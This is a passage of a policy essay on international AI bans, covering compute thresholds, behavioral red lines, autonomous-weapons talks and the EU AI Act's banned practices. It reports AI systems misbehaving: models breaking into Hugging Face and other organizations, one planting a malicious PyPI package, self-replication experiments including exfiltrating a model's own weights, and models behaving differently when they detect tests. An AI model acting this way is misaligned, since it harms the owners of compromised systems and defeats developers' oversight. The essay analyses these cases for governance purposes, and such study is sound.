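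Governments have reasons to set the limit high and reasons to set it low. A high limit, such as Aguirre's 10²⁷ FLOP, would be easier to enforce because only huge facilities could break it. But it would also allow models trained with up to a thousand times as much compute as the MIRI draft would permit. If training efficiency triples each year, that gap equals a little over six years of progress.

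The MIRI draft would restrict research that makes training more efficient, so that the limit on training compute would not have to keep falling. But "research that advances toward superintelligence" is much vaguer than 10²⁴ FLOP. A paper on making medical software cheaper to train might also help someone train a general model. Scher and colleagues argue that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Even so, the compute limit would depend on a research ban with less clear boundaries.

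If efficiency improved anyway, the coalition's technical body could immediately lower the limits for 30 days. The United States and China would both have to approve the change for it to last longer. If either refused, the old limits would return, although they would no longer offer the intended protection.

### Company size

California and New York also use revenue to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. In both states, a developer that trains a model above the compute threshold counts as "large" if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. New York originally applied its law to developers that had spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million on compute in total. Lawmakers replaced this test with the revenue threshold, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

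Accountants already calculate revenue, and it doesn't change when someone finds a better training method. A revenue threshold also spares universities and small companies, which may be what France and Germany want from a higher compute threshold. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a start-up can raise billions of dollars from investors and train a very capable model before it sells anything. California's law partly addresses this by counting the revenue of a developer's affiliates, which could include major investors, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

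Revenue is a reasonable way to decide which companies can afford to write safety reports. But an international ban based on revenue would miss the projects that rival governments worry about most, such as secret military laboratories, which earn no revenue.

### Whether an arbitrary number is a defect

No theory of AI explains why the limit on training compute should be 10²⁴ FLOP rather than 0.9 × 10²⁴ or 1.1 × 10²⁴. But the blinding laser treaty's threshold of 20/200 vision is just as arbitrary, so arbitrariness alone is no reason to reject a compute limit.

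Schelling's account of focal points helps explain why all the thresholds in these laws are powers of ten. A government that asked for a limit of 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would look as if it were making room for a particular company. But no one power of ten stands out from the others the way "no gas" stands out from "some gas". The European Commission changed its threshold for general-purpose models by a whole power of ten, which suggests that a threshold that is hard to adjust by 10 percent may be fairly easy to adjust tenfold.

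Measurement errors matter less. The EU lets developers' estimates be wrong by up to 30 percent, so a developer could honestly report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that used 1.17 × 10²⁵. The model would exceed the threshold but would hardly be more dangerous than one that complied. Rivals may still distrust each other over such errors. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests in 1974 but did not bring it into force until 1990, after they had agreed on better ways to measure each other's explosions.

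Developers can plan a training run to fall just below a compute limit, which weapon designers can't do with the laser treaty's limit on eye damage. A company can plan a run of 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP and spend the rest of its budget on better data, more efficient methods or run-time compute. The limit can still work if governments set it well below the level they consider dangerous, as the MIRI draft tries to do. However, it gives companies a strong reason to work on the improvements that make it outdated.

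The laser treaty's threshold, 20/200 vision, also describes the injury the treaty is meant to prevent, and that injury is as disabling now as it was in 1995. A compute limit measures an input to training, and the amount needed to do harm keeps falling. The better comparison is the 14-day limit on growing human embryos, which scientists began to reconsider soon after they could grow embryos that long. A compute limit would restrict companies as soon as it took effect, and governments would have to lower it every year or two while those companies lobbied to raise it.

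## Forbidding named AI behaviors

Red lines on behavior prohibit specific acts by any AI system, such as breaking into a hospital's computers. A compute limit has to be lowered as training becomes more efficient, but a red line is meant to stay the same, because the act does the same damage however the developer trained the model.

### The Beijing statement and the Global Call

In March 2024, scientists met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of computing's Turing Award, took part, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The meeting's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (IDAIS, 2024) proposes five red lines. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed in September 2025. Its text lists no red lines,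 but the questions and answers below it originally gave eight examples, four about human uses of AI and four about AI behavior.

| Danger | Beijing statement, 2024 | Global Call's examples, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | No system able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | No developing or deploying systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorization |
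| Cyberattacks | No system able to carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | No uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure |
| Weapons of mass destruction | No system that substantially increases anyone's ability to design them | No deploying systems that facilitate their development |
| Power-seeking | No actions that unduly increase a system's own power and influence | Not listed |
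| Deception | No system able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about the other four lines | Not listed |
| Resisting shutdown | Not listed | No developing systems that people can't immediately terminate after losing control of them |

Most of these lines forbid an ability rather than an act. In the Beijing statement, a system could cross the lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception without doing any of these things, because it only has to be *able* to do them. The Global Call also describes ability when it defines behaviors as "what the AI systems can do". Its examples are therefore capability thresholds without a number, and they have the same problems as other capability thresholds.

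Both lists also exclude minor cyberattacks. A model that broke into a company's network and did little damage would probably cross neither line, and if it did more damage, people would have to argue about whether the damage was "serious". By contrast, one behavioral red line that the World Economic Forum (2025) gives as an example, "breaking into computer systems", is as simple as "no gas".

### Habryka's objection

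Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that the Global Call doesn't specify what its lines are. He thought its examples read like ordinary targets for regulation, with no clear point at which governments would have to act. To illustrate, he made up three more in the same form, which would prohibit AI that threatens the jobs of a substantial part of the population, AI that communicates inaccurate things, and AI that takes water from communities short of it. He considers all three terrible policies but found nothing in the call that distinguished them from the real examples. He also expected conflict later, because signatories might have had very different lines in mind.

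Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a lead organizer of the call and the head of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), replied that the call was only a first step. Governments would have to find the best lines afterwards, and a technical body could keep the exact definitions up to date. He conceded that lines on behavior have a gray area, but argued that people can set a threshold even where no obvious one exists. He says regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants do this when they accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, and he doesn't think a limit ten times higher or lower would matter much. He offered OpenAI's "Critical" thresholds as examples of lines that were already usable.

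Segerie is right that an arbitrary line can work, as the laser treaty's threshold of 20/200 vision does. But doctors can measure eyesight, and engineers can use tests of parts and decades of flight records to estimate how often an aircraft will fail. Nobody has a comparable way to estimate the chance that a new AI model will cause a catastrophe. Segerie's other example is also weaker now, because OpenAI and its critics later disagreed about whether the models that broke into Hugging Face were Critical.

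The later conflict that Habryka worries about has a precedent in the United Nations talks on cloning, which produced no treaty even though nearly every government opposed cloning babies. The Global Call's organizers say their campaign doesn't focus on endorsing specific lines. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report by The Future Society, one of the organizers, describes discussions in Athens that produced seven areas for red lines, from manipulation to lethal autonomous weapons. The specific lines listed in the report "do not represent full consensus among participants".

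### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The Global Call asked governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026, but they had not done so as of early December.

Twenty-two leaders signed a statement on September 21 that appears in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked companies for mandatory testing before release. They also asked United Nations members to explore creating an institution that could convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement isn't binding and doesn't specify the thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

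France hosted a second effort on November 9. Its text, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments, including Britain, France, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public collection of testing methods. Developers also promised to be able to shut down model operations "within their control", including during training.

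The Paris declaration names loss of control as a risk but doesn't forbid any behavior. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the declaration contains no shared risk limits and that Google, Meta, the United States and China didn't sign it. Segerie's organization, CeSIA, said that the declaration was too weak.

On November 30, the leaders of several AI companies asked for stricter limits. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a proposal by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. It isn't clear what counts as control. A company might say it controls a model because it can switch the model off, even if nobody there has time to check the model's work. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) found "no new laws, no real enforcement" in the eleven weeks since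 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, first asked for oversight.

### Self-replication

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends defining a red line by starting with clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable cases, then narrowing the gap between them. The article describes self-replication as easier to define than power-seeking because self-replication involves identifiable actions and outcomes. For power-seeking, it tentatively suggests forbidding any action that gives a system a "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". Read literally, that rule could forbid a model from installing useful software to finish an assigned task.

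But researchers have already disagreed about whether models have crossed the line on self-replication. In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They connected two openly available models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, to software that let the models run commands on a computer, and told them to replicate themselves. Meta's model produced a separate, working copy in 50 percent of trials, and Alibaba's did so in 90 percent.

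Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reached a different conclusion. Its RepliBench tests, published in April 2025, divide self-replication into four parts:

1. obtaining money and computing power
2. getting the model's own parameters out of the developer's systems
3. installing a copy on other computers
4. keeping the copy running for a long time

The best model in the tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. On the hardest versions, this fell to 9. Models could rent computers from cloud companies but struggled to pass identity checks. In December 2025, the institute reported that success rates on its replication tests had risen from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent. It still thought models were unlikely to succeed in the real world.

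The two teams mainly disagree about what counts as self-replication. In the Fudan experiment, the model's files were already on the computer where the copy ran, and the model didn't have to steal anything, pay for anything or hide from anyone. The British institute considers those steps part of self-replication.

The Beijing wording doesn't settle the disagreement. It forbids systems able to copy themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". The Fudan researchers gave the models no help, but they did give approval by telling them to replicate. But the line is about ability, and a model that can copy itself when told to can presumably also do so unprompted. On this reading, the models crossed the line in 2024, and so would almost any model that can run ordinary commands and reach its own files. The British institute's version fits the danger much better, but it replaces a yes-or-no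 question with a set of success rates that rise each year.

A treaty could instead forbid an event, such as a copy of a model running on a computer whose owner never agreed to host it. A single copy on a stranger's server would violate the ban, but the Fudan copies wouldn't, because the researchers owned the computer. This is a much brighter line, but by the time anyone finds the copy, the developer may no longer be able to switch it off. The shutdown promise in the Paris declaration wouldn't help, because it covers only operations within the developer's control.

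The other half of the Beijing line, on AI that improves itself, has a different problem. Engineers already use models to write and debug the software behind later models. If an engineer approves a thousand changes with a single click, the company has explicit human approval, even though the engineer contributed almost nothing.

### Unauthorized access

Breaking into someone else's computer is a better candidate for a bright line. Many countries already punish people for it, and it is usually clear whether the owner gave permission. The leaders who signed the September statement could write that AI systems had recently gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems" without first determining how good those systems were at hacking.

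Besides the Hugging Face breach, the best-known cases come from Anthropic. On July 30, 2026, it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests of their hacking skills. One of the models, Mythos 5, had also put a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems.

These cases raise two questions about what a ban on break-ins should cover. People who install a malicious package let it into their computers themselves, so the ban would have to include entry by deception. That shouldn't be difficult, because the law already has to deal with human hackers who use the same trick. The second question is whether the ban should include break-ins made by mistake. If a model told to attack something in a test reaches a real company, it may treat the company as part of the exercise. Including these mistakes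 would make the line brighter, because investigators wouldn't have to establish what the model had taken its target to be.

Recognizing a violation is harder than defining one. The tests that led to Anthropic's breaches began in April, about three months before the public heard about them. A victim may notice an intrusion without knowing an AI was responsible, and the developer may not have read its own record of what the model did. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed its break-in four days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own models.

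Developers could shorten this delay by monitoring everything their models do, as OpenAI began to do with Astra. They would also have to report what they find. The Paris signatories recognized the value of sharing "timely information" about serious incidents, but they didn't set a deadline.

The delay could be much longer between rival countries. A government that finds an intruder in its networks already has trouble proving which country the intruder came from. To show that someone had broken a treaty on AI behavior, it would also have to prove that an AI had acted without orders.

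### Acts that nobody designed

The bans on blinding lasers and human cloning can address a person's decision, because an army knows when it is building a blinding laser and a doctor knows when the embryo being implanted is a clone. An AI system, however, can behave harmfully even though nobody designed it to. For example, OpenAI had not chosen Hugging Face as a target.

Rivals have more trouble using the line as a signal when a model can cross it by accident, because an accident reveals much less about a government's intentions than a deliberate violation does. Rivals may retaliate anyway, as Britain did after the accidental bombing of London in 1940. A government that had ordered an attack could also blame a malfunctioning model. A treaty would need investigators who could tell the difference and who had access to the developer's records.

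The rule could forbid the act and hold the developer responsible, whatever the developer intended. Each confirmed break-in could have a fixed consequence, such as suspending the model until outside investigators have explained what happened. This would suit violations that are serious but survivable, but would be nearly useless if the first violation were catastrophic.

Most of the Beijing lines forbid systems that are able to commit the act. Such a ban would apply earlier than a ban on the act itself, but regulators would have to measure ability on a continuous scale, and they would be banning something useful. A model that can find a way into a bank's network can also show the bank what to repair. OpenAI released Astra despite rating it Critical.

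The OECD article favors requiring developers to prove beforehand that their systems will not cross the line. The IDAIS statement also puts the burden of proof on developers, who could meet it with "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs".

Testing alone can't prove very much about rare events. Suppose a model breaks into outside systems in a fraction *p* of its tasks, and testers run it *n* times without seeing this happen. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that testers can't rule out with 95 percent confidence is the one at which this chance is 5 percent, which for large *n* is roughly

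$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After a thousand clean runs, the break-in rate could therefore still be 0.3 percent, or three per thousand tasks. If customers gave the model a million tasks a day and the government tolerated one break-in a year, testers would need about 1.1 billion clean runs, equal to three years of customer tasks.

Even this assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave differently when it detects a test. It also assumes that nobody is trying to cause a violation, but people search for *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The OECD article concludes that statistical error bounds are insufficient and that developers of many current language models "probably" can't prove compliance.

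The article doesn't treat this as a reason to relax the requirement. It compares AI to nuclear power, where an operator must show that a plant is extremely unlikely to fail before switching it on, even if nobody yet knows how to build such a plant. The comparison is fair if the possible harm is as great as the article claims. But under this requirement, a treaty that appeared to forbid only self-replication would forbid many of today's language models, including some that never replicate.

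Requiring developers to prove that a model will never break into a network also means that observers must judge whether the evidence is sufficient. Without that requirement, they would have to agree on whether a break-in had occurred, which is a factual question even if it takes months to answer. A national regulator can judge a developer's evidence, as aviation regulators do, but rival governments would have little reason to accept each other's conclusions.

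### Lines crossed without consequence

David Manheim, a researcher who studies catastrophic risks, argued in February 2026 that AI developers had already crossed most of the plausible red lines. For example, some early proposals ruled out letting AI act independently on the internet, and companies now sell AI agents that do this. He says the abilities arrive gradually, and people start arguing about the definition only after the models are on sale. He thinks that each line people draw and then ignore weakens the next, and he fears that even a deadly chemical attack planned with AI would look like one more crossed line. He wants no new lines without political enforcement behind them, and he wants governments to be able to monitor AI systems and shut them down if necessary.

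Karl von Wendt, whose earlier writing on red lines Manheim had cited, replied that murders don't make the law against murder useless. He also defines a red line differently, as a rule for developers, such as a limit on compute or a required test, rather than a warning triggered when a model shows some ability. He agreed that red lines need enforcement and that drawing too many and ignoring them makes people numb to them.

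Another critic said AI had not crossed the line on chemical weapons, because a model can't supply controlled ingredients, expensive equipment or practical laboratory skill. Manheim answered that even a small terrorist group could afford the equipment and that models could help with the rest. They could not agree on whether anyone had crossed the line, which is the pattern Manheim was complaining about.

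His argument fits Schelling's account of how small violations erode a prohibition, but it applies only to lines that someone had promised to keep. No government had forbidden AI to browse the internet, so companies broke no commitment when they allowed it. The thresholds that OpenAI and Anthropic set for themselves are better examples of such lines. Crossing a line can also have consequences. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face breach, for example, but it imposed that penalty on itself, and no rule required its competitors to do the same.

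A line can also recover after states have openly violated it, as the ban on poison gas did after the First World War.

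## Forbidding named uses of AI

A ban can also forbid particular uses of AI, such as scoring citizens or choosing whom to kill in war, and leave other uses legal. The treaty on blinding lasers did something similar, since it let armies keep lasers for purposes other than blinding people. Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike, therefore took the treaty as their model.

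### The laser treaty as a model for "killer robots"

In its 2015 memorandum to treaty delegates, Human Rights Watch argued that governments had already overcome the main objections to a ban on autonomous weapons when they banned blinding lasers. Some had feared that the laser ban would hold back useful technology, but armies still guide bombs with lasers and surgeons still correct eyesight with them. A ban on autonomous weapons would similarly allow self-driving cars and remotely piloted drones. It would cover research only if the results could serve no other purpose, or if the researchers explicitly intended them for such weapons.

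The memorandum also recalls an argument that banning blinding lasers was in rich countries' own interest. A blinding laser would have cost no more than an ordinary rifle, so rich countries could not have kept the weapon to themselves for long. In 2015, thousands of AI and robotics researchers made the same prediction about autonomous weapons.

Human Rights Watch conceded that blinding lasers are one type of weapon while autonomous weapons are a broad class, and that autonomous weapons might transform warfare, which the lasers would not have done. It concluded that these differences made a ban on autonomous weapons more urgent. Their potential to transform warfare is a good reason to want a ban, but armies could refuse one for the same reason.

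Crootof replied that only one of the factors behind successful bans, an active public campaign, clearly favored a ban on autonomous weapons. She objected that armies already used weapons that chose their own targets, and that nobody agreed on what separated these from the "fully" autonomous weapons campaigners wanted to ban. With blinding lasers, states knew exactly which capability they were giving up. She also thought violations would be very hard to identify, because autonomy is hidden inside the weapon.

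The ethicist Wendell Wallach, who supports a ban, writes in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Communications of the ACM) that lethal autonomy is a "feature set" rather than a weapon, and that armies can add it to many weapons, if not all. The difference between a lethal robot and a harmless one may be a switch or a few lines of code, which inspectors would struggle to detect.

Wallach would therefore start with a moral principle instead of a bright line. Governments would first agree that machines should not make life-and-death decisions about humans, then work through the ambiguous cases and grant exceptions, such as for systems that shoot down incoming missiles. Anyone who wanted an exception would have to ensure that the weapon was controllable. Without a court they all trust, rival armies would probably each decide their own ambiguous cases.

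*How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) compares the campaigns against blinding lasers, landmines and autonomous weapons. The first two campaigns had the simple messages that blinding is cruel and that mines maim civilians. Both weapons were fairly easy to recognize and caused distinctive injuries. An autonomous drone may look exactly like a remotely piloted one, and its victims have no characteristic wound. The paper concludes that campaigners should stop treating autonomy as a category of weapon and ask for a law that requires human control.

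Their account of landmines complicates the idea that states give up only what they don't value. Armies considered mines indispensable until campaigners publicized the injuries and studies found that mines had little effect on the outcome of wars. A landmine is also autonomous in a crude sense, since nobody decides to set it off when someone steps on it. Wallach calls mines the "dumbest" autonomous weapons. Most governments have therefore already banned one kind of autonomous weapon, but they did it by naming the product. Since Russia invaded Ukraine, five of its neighbors have left the treaty, despite its clear wording, because they want mines for their defense.

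### One drone with five settings

Weapons that can choose their own targets aren't new. Rosert and Sauer give the example of the Harpy, a munition that circles until it finds a target and attacks it without human intervention. Suppose an army buys a similar drone whose software offers five settings.

| Setting | What the operator does | Does the drone select and attack on its own? | Legal if a person must approve each strike? |
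|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watches the video and fires at a truck | No | Yes |
| 2 | Approves or rejects each target the drone proposes | No | Yes |
| 3 | Has ten seconds to veto each attack | Arguably | No |
| 4 | Picks one truck, which the drone follows and hits after losing radio contact | Arguably not | Arguably |
| 5 | Marks an area on a map and tells the drone to attack any tank there for two hours | Yes | No |

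The camera and the warhead are the same in every row. Neither an observer who watched the drone hit a tank nor an inspector who examined the wreckage could tell which setting the operator had chosen. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026) notes that public information often doesn't establish how far humans were involved in particular attacks.

The effect of even the second setting depends on the operator. If the drone proposes 100 targets an hour, the operator has 36 seconds for each. A conscientious operator might reject half of them, while an exhausted one might approve them all without looking. Both would comply with a rule requiring a person to approve every strike.

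A stricter rule can cover weapons that states don't intend to give up. Wallach imagines soldiers loading Big Dog, a four-legged robot, with explosives and sending it to a military outpost. By the time it arrives, the outpost has become a makeshift hospital. A strong requirement for human control would require someone to check the site before the robot explodes. But a cruise missile can also hit a place that has changed since its launch, and commanders often can't redirect it. Governments will want a definition that covers the robot but not their missiles.

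### The definition of September 2026

Governments have been discussing these questions since 2014 under the 1980 convention that includes the laser protocol. On September 5, 2026, an expert group finished a text that could become the basis for a treaty. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the text is not binding, but all 128 states in the convention agreed to it.

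An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The group then had to decide whether the definition should depend on what a weapon was designed for. On the last day, the chair explained that it depends on what the weapon "is capable of". He added that the group had considered proposals based on purpose or primary function but had not adopted them, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, which is not an official record.

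The drafters thus rejected the purpose test that the laser treaty relies on, so nobody has to prove what a weapon's designers intended. The drone in the example would count as autonomous because it has a fifth setting, even if its operators only ever used the first. But an inspector would have to know what the software can do, and a manufacturer could sell the drone with four settings and add the fifth in an update.

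The chair also clarified when a human choice of targets is specific enough. If soldiers pick out a particular enemy formation, they have selected the target, but if they only name a category, such as tanks, and leave the drone to determine which ones to hit, the drone is selecting the targets. It is therefore easier to argue that a drone falls outside the definition if it is limited to the first four settings than if it has the fifth.

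Some governments accepted a broad definition of autonomous weapons partly because the definition itself bans nothing. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records that France wanted to keep it broad, and that several delegations stressed that the prohibitions would come elsewhere in the text. Governments also argued for a decade over the word "lethal". China, Russia, the United States and others insisted on keeping it, although a weapon that picks its own targets raises many of the same questions if it only injures people.

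The part that restricts weapons is much less precise. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text restricts systems that cannot comply with the laws of war and affirms that compliance requires human control and judgment. Those laws already applied to every weapon, so this adds little that a rival could cite as a new limit. The final version also dropped references to the weapons' design and development and to whether their behavior is predictable and explainable, because Russia, the United States and other states insisted on it.

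Rosert and Sauer recommended a requirement for human control, and the text now has one, but governments disagree about what it means. Turkey stated for the record that it should not mean constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. A week later, Russia's delegate said that states should decide on the forms of control for themselves, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* preparations. If each army judges its own compliance, it can claim that almost any of the five settings meets the requirement.

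The ICRC (2026) proposed a sharper line, a ban on autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly". The words "or used" would avoid the gap that the laser treaty leaves for rangefinders. The ICRC would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. But tanks have crews, so an army could kill people with an autonomous weapon and say it was aiming at the vehicle.

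### Two more years of talks

Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries wanted the convention's review conference in November 2026 to start negotiating binding rules, but it ended on November 21 without a mandate to do so. Governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The expert group will also recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A month before the conference, 163 states had supported a call in the United Nations General Assembly to negotiate an instrument. But the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments.

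The convention adopted the laser protocol under the same consensus rule, once the United States had dropped its opposition, so the rule doesn't fully explain the failure. There has been no comparable change of mind on autonomous weapons. Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that the weapons had big advantages, including under the laws of war.

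In 2015 Crootof could reasonably treat the lack of a definition of autonomous weapons as a major obstacle to a ban. Governments have since agreed on a working definition but still haven't banned the weapons, which suggests that the weapons' military value is now the larger obstacle. But governments may have accepted the definition only because it doesn't yet restrict them, and they could dispute it again once it is part of a binding ban.

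The United States and China have reached a looser understanding. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

As Bessent described it, the understanding might not forbid any of the drone's five settings. A person is involved even in the fifth, because someone marks the area and launches the drone. Limiting the promise to "major" military actions would make it easier for armies to accept, but the two governments would then have to agree on which actions are major. Without a published text, neither could show that the other had broken the promise.

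An earlier agreement between the United States and China drew a clearer line because it named a specific decision, so nobody has to judge what counts as a major action. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the affirmation.

### The European Union's list of banned practices

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act shows how use bans work once they are law. Since February 2, 2025, it has prohibited companies and public authorities from selling or using AI for eight practices:

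- manipulating or deceiving people in ways likely to cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation in ways likely to cause such harm
- social scoring
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
- building facial recognition databases by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
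- inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data, such as faces, to deduce people's race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation
- identifying people remotely in public places in real time for law enforcement, with exceptions such as searching for kidnapping victims

Two days after the bans took effect, the European Commission published about 140 pages of guidelines on what this one article means. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the courts can settle the article's meaning, but they show how much its short descriptions leave open.

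Banks, insurers and online shops score people, so a ban on all scoring would reach beyond the usual picture of social scoring, in which a government denies train tickets to citizens with low scores. Article 5 therefore bans a score based on someone's behavior or personal characteristics only if it leads to the person being treated badly, either in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from or in a way that is unjustified or out of proportion to what they did.

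The Commission had to explain which settings are related. An insurer may charge a driver more because a device in the car shows that he speeds, but it may not price life insurance using bank records of spending irrelevant to the policy. Both examples are sensible, but many cases lie between them. Someone who spends heavily on cigarettes probably has a higher risk of dying early, so an insurer could argue that those purchases are relevant. "Unrelated" and "disproportionate" are standards that regulators have to apply case by case.

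The ban on manipulation is even harder to apply. A regulator has to show that the system used a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, that this seriously impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, that they decided differently as a result, and that significant harm followed or was reasonably likely. Advertisers also influence decisions, so the Commission had to distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. It says the ban wouldn't normally apply to a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because significant harm is unlikely.

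Article 5 of the EU AI Act covers techniques with either the objective or the effect of distorting behavior, so regulators don't always have to prove intent. This helps because a chatbot trained to please its users may learn to manipulate them without anyone intending it. But regulators still have to show what the users would otherwise have decided. If a chatbot persuades 10,000 people to buy a risky investment, some of them would have bought it anyway, and regulators have no record of which ones.

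The other bans are easier to apply because they name a place or a product. An employer either has software that reads workers' emotions or doesn't. But the law still had to specify that tiredness is not an emotion, so that a company can use a camera to check whether its drivers are falling asleep.

### Enforcement

Since August 2025, a company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. National authorities do most of the enforcing, and several governments missed the deadline for appointing them. There is no well-known case of a fine under Article 5 itself. That could mean companies have dropped the banned practices, regulators are not yet looking for them, or violations of the vaguer bans are too hard to prove.

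The best-known penalties for a practice on the list of banned uses came from an older law. In 2024, the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI €30.5 million under European privacy rules for building a database of faces from the internet. A clear line made the violation easy to establish, since the database was Clearview's product, but it didn't make the company pay. Clearview, an American company, had no office in the European Union and called the decision unenforceable.

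### Intimate images

The newest ban in the AI Act, which began to apply on December 2, 2026, covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It also covers material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows the person in sexually explicit activity, without their consent. Lawmakers added the ban in an amendment that took effect in July, after people used the chatbot Grok to produce sexualized images of real people at the start of the year.

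Under the ban, a company may not sell an AI system in the European Union if the system's purpose is to make such material, or if it lacks reasonable safety measures to prevent people from using it to do so. Users covered by the act also may not use an AI system to make such material.

The forbidden result is much easier to recognize than manipulation. Anyone can see whether a picture shows a particular woman naked, and she can say whether she agreed. Consent is irrelevant for child abuse material. Nobody has to show that the picture changed a decision or estimate how much harm it did. Few legitimate businesses want an exception, and an app's purpose is clear if it is advertised as a way to undress people in photographs.

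The second situation is less clear because it covers general image generators, which people also use to make advertisements and birthday cards. If users ask a popular generator for a million forbidden images a day and its filters stop 99.9 percent of them, a thousand still get through. A regulator would have to decide whether those filters were reasonable, and the answer might change as better filters became available. A law that sets a bright line for single-purpose apps therefore becomes a standard when it is applied to general models.

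### Narrow products and catastrophic risks

The clearest of these bans concern narrow products, such as undressing apps, face databases and landmines. Most people can do without them, so lawmakers needed few exceptions. The bans on manipulation and social scoring cover broad kinds of activity that are hard to separate from ordinary business, and they needed qualifications that make them hard to apply. A narrow ban can still be unclear, as the fatigue camera shows, but it leaves fewer borderline cases.

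The catastrophes that people want to prevent by banning superintelligence wouldn't come from a narrow product. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes, as well as research and testing before a system reaches the market. A company could train a model capable of disempowering humanity without breaking Article 5, as long as it didn't sell the model or use it for a listed practice. The Hugging Face breach, for example, involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

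A ban on a use of AI is also directed at the people who use it. It can deter a general from putting a machine in charge of a weapon, or an official from using one to score citizens, but it has much less effect on a system that acts against its developer's wishes.

Bans on named uses are more relevant to catastrophes that someone would have to choose to cause. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons is the best example. A launch is a discrete act, and Wallach thinks no country should want autonomous weapons that can carry one out. But a president with ten minutes to respond to a warning might approve whatever an AI system recommends, and this wouldn't break the ban because a human would still have made the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

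Lawmakers could extend the approach of the intimate-image ban to larger dangers by forbidding anyone to sell a general model without reasonable safeguards against uses such as making biological weapons. This would cover the models themselves without listing every harmful use. Regulators would then have to judge how capable each model was and how well its safeguards worked, the same questions that OpenAI and its critics could not settle about the Critical threshold. The rule would also not apply to a model that a company or an army built and kept for itself.
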